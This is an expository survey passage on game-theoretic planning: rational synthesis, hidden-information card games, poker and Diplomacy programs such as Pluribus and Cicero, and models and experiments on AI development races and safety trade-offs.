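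Fisman and colleagues introduced rational synthesis to make use of these goals. The designer supplies a specification for the program and a goal for each outside component, and the computer returns a program and a suggested strategy for each component. If all the components follow their suggested strategies, the program meets its specification. In the basic version, these strategies also form a Nash equilibrium among the components.

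One example is a file-sharing network of two computers. Each has the goal of downloading forever and gains nothing by uploading, but it can download only when the other uploads. A program can't guarantee itself even one download against a hostile opponent. But if it uploads once and then copies the other computer's previous action, the other computer can keep downloading only if it keeps uploading. Both then succeed as long as the other computer pursues its goal. For specifications in temporal logic, finding such solutions is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

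This approach gives a much weaker guarantee. An ordinary synthesized program works for every sequence of inputs that the model allows, while this one is sure to work only if the other components follow their suggested strategies. Fisman and colleagues write that if one component departs from its strategy in a Nash equilibrium, "nothing is guaranteed". For example, if a bug stops the other computer from uploading, the program uploads once and never downloads anything.

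Even components that pursue their goals can be a problem. In the dam game with the extra move, suppose the grid's goal is to receive power infinitely often. A solution could have the grid request power only at Medium, and the grid would have no reason to deviate. But the solution also needs a strategy for the weather. Since the weather has no goal, it cannot gain by deviating from any strategy, so the solution can rely on rain arriving whenever the reservoir is low.

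A stricter version of the problem avoids this. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) distinguishes cooperative rational synthesis, in which the designer can choose the equilibrium, from non-cooperative rational synthesis, in which the program must succeed in every equilibrium. The dam has no non-cooperative solution. In a permanent drought, the grid will miss its goal whatever it does, so it loses nothing by asking for power at Low and causing a failure.

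The stricter, non-cooperative version can also be impossible to compute. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) studies players who rank endless games by a rule that a finite-state machine can apply. For such players, an algorithm can always solve the cooperative problem, but no algorithm can solve every case of the non-cooperative problem, even with only two players. Hidden information makes rational synthesis harder too. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* lists three cases that algorithms were known to handle: the environment has only one component, all the components' actions are public, or only the program has imperfect information. The first two cases match the common simplifications of treating all outsiders as one and making their moves visible.

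A turn-based game on a graph always has a Nash equilibrium that requires no randomization, but some of these equilibria are implausible. In Brice's example, two people will both earn money if each signs a document, one after the other. If neither ever signs, that is an equilibrium, even though the second person would gain by signing once the first had. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves. Brice proves that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete for several common types of goal.

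Brice also examines rational verification, which checks whether a given program succeeds against every rational response from the other players. In some games, a program can leave the others with no rational response, so it passes however badly it behaves. A program that succeeds by making its assumption false has the same defect. To fix this, Brice tests the program against responses that are as close to rational as possible.

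Bloem and colleagues find rational synthesis unsatisfactory for systems built from separate components, because a later version of a component may behave differently while still meeting its specification. They describe an alternative, assume-guarantee synthesis, where each component must work with any version of the other that meets the other's specification. Suppose one component must keep sending signals, but never two in a row, and a second must repeat each signal one step later. If the first signals every third step, a second component that also runs on a three-step cycle would work, but it would fail if the first switched to every other step. A component that reads each signal and copies it one step later works with every valid version of the first.

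This stronger guarantee is not always possible. Suppose the second component must also never stay silent for two steps in a row. The two components can still succeed together if the first signals every other step. But the first component's specification allows it to signal less often, and then no version of the second could meet both of its requirements.

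## Card games and Diplomacy: hidden information and simultaneous moves

The controller in the dam game can see the water level and every request for power, but a card player can't see the other players' hands. A bridge hand can be any of about 635 billion sets of 13 cards. No program can track every combination of hands the players might hold through a full deal, so many programs search the game as if all the cards were face up.

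### Dealing the unseen cards at random

In bridge, two pairs of partners compete to win tricks, each made up of one card from every player. One player, the declarer, tries to win a promised number of tricks and also plays their partner's cards, which lie face up. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) describes a bridge program from 1998. To choose a card, the program deals the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, keeping each deal consistent with the bidding and the play so far. For each deal and each card it could play, it works out what the result would be if everyone could see all the hands. It then plays the card with the best average result. This method is called perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling.

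The bridge program GIB solved 100 of 180 set problems for declarers, while an established rival solved 33. At the 1998 world championships, GIB competed against 34 of the best card players in the world, led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. Ginsberg reports that all the other competitive bridge programs then switched to similar methods.

### A coin that only the program can see

Frank and Basin (1996) argued in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* that this approach must play suboptimally because of two separate errors, which taking more samples does not fix.

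A game with a hidden coin illustrates the first error, called strategy fusion. The player can take a guaranteed score of 0.5, or guess how the coin landed and score 1 if right and −1 if wrong.

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Guess tails | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guessing, as the method values it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

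The best guess is heads in every sample with heads and tails in every sample with tails. The method therefore values guessing at 1, although its true value is 0, and gives up the safe 0.5. Its mistake is to find the best move in each deal before averaging the results. A real player must make the same move in all deals that look alike, so the correct calculation averages each move's results first and then picks the best move. The telecom provider made the same mistake when it planned to withdraw its discount in response to reactions it couldn't yet see.

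Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that the error leads to a bad move only if there is a better option elsewhere. If the safe payment were −0.5, the method would still overvalue guessing, but guessing would be the right choice.

Ginsberg gives an example from bridge in which the declarer needs to know which opponent holds a certain queen, and either is equally likely to have it. One plan works if West has it, another works if East has it, a third postpones choosing between the first two, and a fourth works in both cases. GIB rates the third and fourth plans as equally certain to succeed and picks between them at random. But the third plan works only half the time unless the declarer learns where the queen is before having to choose.

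The method also gives the player no reason to gather information. Suppose the player in the coin game could give up 0.1 of the payoff to look at the coin before guessing. Looking is worth 0.9, but the method assigns a blind guess a value of 1, so it never selects looking. Worst-case planners also undervalue tests, as Savage complained, but this method does so because it already assumes that the player will know the answer.

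### What an opponent's choice reveals

Frank and Basin's second error, non-locality, comes from ignoring what earlier choices reveal. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one. The opponent can win by ending the game at once with a strong hand, but would lose by doing so with a weak one and so lets play continue. The player must then choose between a move that wins only against a strong hand and one that wins only against a weak hand.

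An opponent with a strong hand would already have ended the game, so if play continues, the hand must be weak. A program that ignores this when it samples the opponent's possible hands will deal strong and weak ones equally often, rate its two moves as equal and lose half the time. Unlike in chess, the value of a position here depends on what the opponent could have done earlier as well as on what can happen next.

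GIB partly corrects for this by giving some deals more weight than others. Suppose West is equally likely to have the king or not, and would play it 80% of the time if he had it. If West plays a low card instead, the probability that he has the king falls from 1/2 to 1/6. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) warns that such inferences make a program easier to exploit. An opponent who knows how the program reasons can hold back the king to mislead it.

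Other programs correct the search itself. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) describes one that keeps a separate result for each deal instead of a single average. In the coin game, guessing heads would give the pair (1, −1) and guessing tails (−1, 1). The pair (1, 1) never appears, because no single guess produces it. This search still assumes that the opponents can see all the cards. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the search treats all the cards as visible. This improved play most in games where strategy fusion does a lot of harm.

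### When treating the cards as visible works

Given these errors, Long and colleagues wanted to know why the method plays some card games so well. They suggested that its success depends on three properties of a game:

- Leaf correlation is the probability that a player's last choice makes no difference, because every option gives the same result.
- Bias is the extent to which the game favors one side.
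- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly play reveals the hidden information.

They built artificial two-player games in which each side made several left-or-right choices and the result was a win (1) or a loss (−1). Each player began with one of eight possible sets of private information. For every combination of the three properties, they generated 10,000 games and had the sampling method play each one twice against a near-optimal opponent. They then repeated this with a player that moved at random in place of the sampling method.

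The sampling method did worst when leaf correlation was low. If the last choice decides the game, the method's calculations assume that choice will always be right, so earlier moves seem not to matter. Strong bias helped a little. The method's results also varied with disambiguation, the rate at which hidden information was revealed. It lost most when the rate was moderate and did very well when information was revealed almost at once. When little was revealed, the method's losses were small, but so were the random player's, because luck decided so much.

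Long and colleagues then measured the same properties in real games, including skat, a card game in which one player competes against two others, and Kuhn poker, a two-player version of poker with only three cards.

| | Skat and Hearts | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf correlation | 0.8 to nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias | Varies with the hand | 0.5 |
| Disambiguation factor | About 0.6 | 0 |

In artificial games with properties like those of Skat, the sampling method lost only about 0.1 per game to the near-optimal opponent and did about 0.4 better than random play. Its losses were also small in Skat itself. With three tricks to go, only about 15% of games were still undecided, and in those the method lost an average of 0.42 tournament points through errors. This adds up to about 11 points over a typical tournament of 180 deals, compared with a standard deviation of 778 from luck and other differences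 between deals.

In Kuhn poker, the method earned as much against an equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium strategy would. But against an opponent who knew its weaknesses, it lost 0.166 per game when playing second, where it could have guaranteed a gain of 0.056.

These results suggest a rough test for when models outside card games can assume that moves are visible. The assumption is fairly safe if secrets soon come out on their own and late decisions rarely change the result. It is riskier if a secret can last until the damage is done, like the confidential inquiry in the telecom example, or if a rival is looking for weaknesses in the plan. Long and colleagues caution that their real games lay at the extremes, so they could not check how well the properties predict results in between.

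### Why bluffing needs hidden cards

With perfect information, the opponents also see the player's cards, so the player has no reason to bluff. In a small betting game, two players each put 1 into a pot. The first player gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and the second always has a middle card. The first player can check or bet another 1. After a check, the player with the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding 1 and comparing cards.

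With the cards face up, the second player folds against a high card and calls against a low one. The first player gains 1 with a high card and loses 1 with a low card, for an average of 0.

With the cards face down, the first player can do better by always betting with a high card and betting with a low card one time in three. If the second player always calls, the first player gains 2 with a high card and loses an average of 4/3 with a low one. If the second player always folds, the first player gains 1 with a high card and loses an average of 1/3 with a low one. In both cases, the first player gains 1/3 on average overall.

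A player who never bluffs can't get this 1/3, because the second player can safely fold to every bet. The sampling method never bluffs in this game, because in each sample the opponent sees the low card and calls. Its value of 0 is a valid guarantee but lower than necessary. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian similarly suggest that paranoid search might be less reliable when information is hidden, because an opponent may not know which move is best.

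### Six players at a poker table

Full-size poker programs therefore keep the cards hidden throughout their calculations. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. After each practice hand, it worked out how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative action. It added the difference to that action's running total, called counterfactual regret, and later chose actions with higher totals more often. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

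Pluribus also searches during a game, but it can't give each future position a fixed value as a chess program does. Brown and Sandholm explain why with rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent chooses each option with probability 1/3, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0, so a program might decide to play rock every time. The opponent could then win by switching to paper. Pluribus's search therefore assumes that every player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, not just its actual one, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

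In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over a million dollars. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory bets that set the stakes) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

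No theorem ensures that Pluribus will avoid losing, because von Neumann's result covers only two players. With more players, the outcome can depend heavily on which equilibrium each player follows. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which lemonade sellers choose places on a circle, trying to be as far apart as possible. Three sellers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, and so are three at 1, 5 and 9. But if each seller picks a different equilibrium, they could end up at 12, 5 and 10, with two of them only two hours apart. The training method also isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium when there are more than two players.

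Pluribus doesn't compute the value it could guarantee against five colluding opponents. The professionals it faced played under aliases, didn't know who else was playing and earned more for better individual results. The experiment therefore shows that Pluribus can beat strong players each playing for themselves, but not that it could beat five who secretly shared their cards.

### Seven powers moving at once

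In Diplomacy, helping another player is a normal part of the game. Seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins. On every turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including another player's. Players often have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, and they usually need to randomize to avoid being predictable, as in matching pennies.

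If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centers and divides the result by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with 10 centers scores 51% if the other six have 4 each. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely through self-play. On each turn, DORA takes a limited set of promising orders for every player and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, it played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after a correction for luck.

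Even in the two-player game, DORA could be beaten despite its skill. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games against DORA. In theory, an exact equilibrium strategy would have prevented this, but DORA only approximates one.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA for the seven-player game without messages. They also trained a program by self-play that started from human games and kept using human-like moves as its candidates during training. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. Bakhtin and colleagues ran games in which one copy of a program played among six copies of another.

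| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues think that the programs settled into different equilibria. Two powers can attack a third if one moves and the other supports it, but their orders must match exactly. If two allied programs both try to move, the attack fails, even if each program would do well alongside a copy of itself. The two friendly players who aimed for different corners of the same table had the same problem, but here it is spread over many more decisions.

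The scores against six DORAs also show how independent players can look like a single enemy. Each copy plays for itself, but their orders fit together so well that an outsider scores almost nothing. An environment player would model their effect on the outsider well but their aims poorly.

### Modeling people instead

If human players have their own conventions, a program needs some knowledge of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this knowledge into a program called Diplodocus. They first trained a network to imitate human orders. During planning, each simulated player tries to earn a high score but pays a penalty for moving away from the human probabilities. A number λ sets the size of this penalty. If the other players' choices are fixed, the probability of an action is proportional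 to:

(human probability) × exp(expected score / λ)

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and a second action 10% of the time, but the second has an expected score 0.1 higher. With λ at 1, the simulated player chooses the second action about 11% of the time. With λ at 0.1, this rises to about 23%, and with λ at 0.01, to more than 99.9%. Diplodocus assumes the other players have a range of λ values, including high ones, but uses a low value for its own moves. It therefore expects others to play somewhat like typical people but does not copy their mistakes.

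Diplodocus and two other programs took part in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. BRBot, one of the other programs, had learned the best reply to the imitation network, much as in adversarial risk analysis. The ranks in the table adjust for the strength of opponents and include the 43 participants who played at least five games.

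| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3% | 32 |

DORA was stronger than top players in the two-player game but only about average here. The statistical errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The ranking does fit Bakhtin and colleagues' explanation that an imitation network blunders more often than people do, so a program trained only to exploit it learns to rely on mistakes that people may not make.

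The full game adds private conversations before each turn, and the promises players make in them aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented Cicero, which combines this kind of planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. Cicero predicts each player's orders from the board and from its conversation with that player, without labeling messages as true or false. The prediction depends on how people usually act after such a conversation and on whether the player would gain by breaking a promise.

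In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses angrily, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and prepares to defend itself. If England demands that Cicero leave two important positions undefended, Cicero keeps its armies in place.

Cicero also has to allow for possible private agreements between other players. It draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions for each player, then gives more weight to those whose orders tend to occur together. This lets it estimate how far its opponents are coordinating, whereas the rivals in the three-coin game either shared a signal or didn't. It can prepare for an alliance of two neighbors without treating all six opponents as one enemy.

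Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the 82 people it faced, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, which may have helped hide its occasional odd messages. Cicero considers only how a conversation will affect the current turn, not how it will affect relationships later in the game.

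### When the model of the opponent is wrong

A program that relies on forecasts of its opponents' behavior can lose badly if those forecasts are wrong. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, study a compromise for two-player games with hidden information. The player assumes that the opponent will follow the forecast with probability p and will otherwise play as a worst-case opponent who knows the player's strategy.

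In the betting game above, suppose the forecast is that the second player will call only half the time. Bluffing with every low card then earns 0.5 on average, compared with 1/3 from bluffing one time in three. But if the second player always calls, constant bluffing earns 0. Constant bluffing is therefore better only if the player's confidence in the forecast, p, is above 2/3. A less confident player should take the guaranteed 1/3.

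Large games are harder because programs can search only a limited number of moves ahead. Earlier methods assumed that the opponent would play perfectly after that point, but Milec and colleagues use the forecast beyond it too. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the gains against opponents who made their mistakes late. They doubt that Cicero's approach would transfer directly to games like poker and Battleship, because almost everything in Diplomacy except the conversations is public.

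### Language models at the Diplomacy table

Specialized programs have been able to beat professionals at six-player poker since 2019 and match strong human players at Diplomacy since 2022. More recent research has turned to language models. *DipLLM* (2025) trains one to choose orders in Diplomacy, while *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general-purpose models with no special training. Each model in the second study played France in 20 games with negotiation, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3, one of the two best, usually built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players.

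The models made errors in 6% to 14% of their orders, but these rates are out of date because much stronger models have since appeared. The choice of opponents is a more lasting limitation. DORA's scores depended heavily on who else was playing, and a model that does well against six copies of Devstral-Small may not do well against six people.

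## Teams racing to build AI: how many there are and what they know

A team developing AI may not know how close its rivals are to succeeding, or even how close it is itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which a team can go faster by skimping on safety. It examines how the risk of disaster depends on the number of teams and on what each team knows. Because the model represents each team as a separate player that wants to win, an analyst can also use it to check how treating several rivals as one would change the forecast.

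### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

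A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by at most 1. That is enough to overtake any rival that takes full precautions if μ is 0.1, but usually not if μ is 10.

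All the teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium in three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, which is the only case with complete information, every team knows every team's capability.

### How much safety each team chooses

Start with teams that know nothing about capabilities. They all face the same decision, so suppose they all choose the same safety level s, which gives each a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the probability that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains seε/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which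 costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or total safety if this is more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds a rival winning, and μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose total safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

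A team that knows its own capability can be more careful when it is strong. If two teams each set their safety at a fixed share a of their capability x, a team's score is (1 − a)x and it wins with probability x/μ. Lowering its safety by ε raises its score as much as an extra ε/(1 − a) of capability would, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − a)μ). Each extra win is worth eax, while the added risk of disaster lowers the team's expected payoff by εx/μ. The gain and loss are equal when a = 1/(1 + e), so with e = 1 each team's safety is half its capability. With n teams, the share is 1/(en − e + 1), and safety is again capped at 1.

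If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the leader's safety level is s. The second team can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%.

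Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, but either private or public knowledge can be the most dangerous case. With two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.56 with private knowledge and 0.42 with public knowledge if μ is 1. If μ is 2, the risk is 0.19 with private knowledge and 0.23 with public knowledge.

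The order changes because private and public knowledge create danger in different situations. With private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public knowledge, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. As μ grows, the probability that every team is weak falls much faster than the probability that the top two are close.

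Adding teams can make a race safer when knowledge is private and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but only 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. If μ is 1, the risk is higher with five teams (72%) than with two (56%). In the other two information cases, more teams never make the race safer.

### Merging the rivals

Armstrong and colleagues' solution for public knowledge can be used to calculate the effect of merging two teams, which they don't consider. If three teams race with e = μ = 1, the average gap in capability between the two strongest is 1/4, so the risk of disaster is 0.75. If two of the teams merge into one that has the better of their two capabilities, the average gap rises to 1/3 and the risk falls to 0.67.

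The team left out of the merger is equally likely to be the strongest, second or weakest of the original three. If it is the strongest or second, the merger doesn't change the gap between the top two. If it is the weakest, the two leaders have merged and only have to stay ahead of the weakest team, so the average gap doubles to 1/2 and the risk in this case falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

The error grows with the number of rivals:

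| Number of teams | Risk with separate rivals | Risk with all rivals merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

In this model, a race among many teams is much more dangerous than a race between two. An analyst who treated the rivals as a single team would wrongly conclude that the crowded race is safer.

The merged rival in this calculation wants to win, unlike the hostile environment player in a single-adversary model. A hostile rival would drop all its precautions to stop the advised team. Against such a rival, an advised team that is ahead by 0.3 can still win with a safety level just below 0.3, so its guaranteed value is 0.3. If it is behind, its guaranteed value is 0. This guarantee depends only on the strongest rival, so merging the rivals gives the correct guarantee, even though it gives the wrong risk of disaster.

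The guarantee can also be much lower than the team's expected payoff. With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6 in equilibrium, because the second team would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.6, twice its guaranteed value.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The highest score always wins in this model, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to allow for this, with two states as the racers. If k is a state's score and k′ is its rival's, the state wins with probability

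exp(mk) / (exp(mk) + exp(mk′))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. The original model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness, m, is below 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. When m is infinite, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 0.49 in both cases, so public knowledge is no longer more dangerous.

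When capabilities are public knowledge, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead if they learn that they are close. This incentive to cut precautions depends on small leads being valuable, so it weakens quickly as m falls. When knowledge is private, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and take risks to compensate, and that danger changes more slowly as m falls. Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

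The value of m for AI is hard to determine. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m rises as a technology matures, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a bit more effort might have made no difference. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require. This example fits the model but doesn't measure m. The model also assumes that each state learns its rival's capability either before choosing or never, so it doesn't cover information that arrives after the choice.

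Another extension lets the loser affect safety too, for example by running dangerous tests before the race is over. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, e is 1 and the highest score always wins. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities then choose half as much safety as before. In the example with μ = 2, the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 0.5. Precautions slow a team as much as before, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival.

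### When more competitors make a race safer

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) goes further and assumes that any competitor can cause the catastrophe, so the least careful one determines the risk for all of them. He compares this to the fear during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone no matter who built it.

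In this model, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and a number α determines how much an advantage in strength improves the chance of winning. A competitor that is more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions without adding to the risk, so it does. In equilibrium, all the competitors therefore choose the same level, even if they value winning differently. The competitor that values winning most determines how careful they can all be. A model that merged several competitors into a single rival with their average aims would therefore make that rival too cautious.

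Suppose that the risk of catastrophe rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, and that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. Polborn's formula gives these risks in the safest equilibrium:

| Competitors | Risk if α = 3 | Risk if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In this model, the risk is highest with two competitors, because a small increase in strength is more likely to beat one rival than nine, while a catastrophe is about as bad for a competitor however many rivals it has. Treating a three-way race as a contest between two would therefore overestimate the risk in this model, but underestimate it in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The safest equilibrium may also be too optimistic a forecast, because it is always an equilibrium for everyone to drop all restrictions. A competitor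 that restrained itself alone would become weaker without reducing the risk.

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found the opposite in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They modeled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

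When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and try to win.

If each firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls when the number of firms is below the same critical number and rises when it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. UChicago News adds that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, the others should slow down too. A planner with a single-adversary model would see no benefit in such a commitment, because the environment player gains nothing from a safer race.

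### People in a two-company race

Whereas these models calculate what rational players would do, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with real people. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both participants chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds.

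Each company earned 1 point in a round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were tied. But a winner that had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all its points from the race. A winner that had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers kept their points.

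The rules lead to these average payoffs for a player in the 60% group, if each company sticks to one kind of development:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Of these two plans, a worst-case planner would choose always unsafe, because its minimum payoff is 27.2, compared with 5.4 for always safe. But if both players reason this way, each gets 27.2, while two safe players would get 59 each. Players can also mix safe and unsafe development, which makes it risky to be safe without watching the rival. In a nine-round race, a single unsafe move beats a rival that is always safe. That move carries a risk of less than 7% and raises the player's average payoff to about 103.

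Real players followed neither plan consistently. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the 60% and 90% groups each chose unsafely about 56% of the time. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

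The 10% group, added later, made unsafe choices 64% of the time. This may be a response to the lower risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences in unsafe choices were not statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, after controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. This is what one would expect from people who try to match a rival, not from people who plan for the worst from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one move caused the next.

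The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead choosing unsafe development slightly more often. Unsafe development also puts players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the habits that produced it.

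### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table compares the share of unsafe choices made by five of these models with the share made by people. It also includes a prediction from an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
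|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
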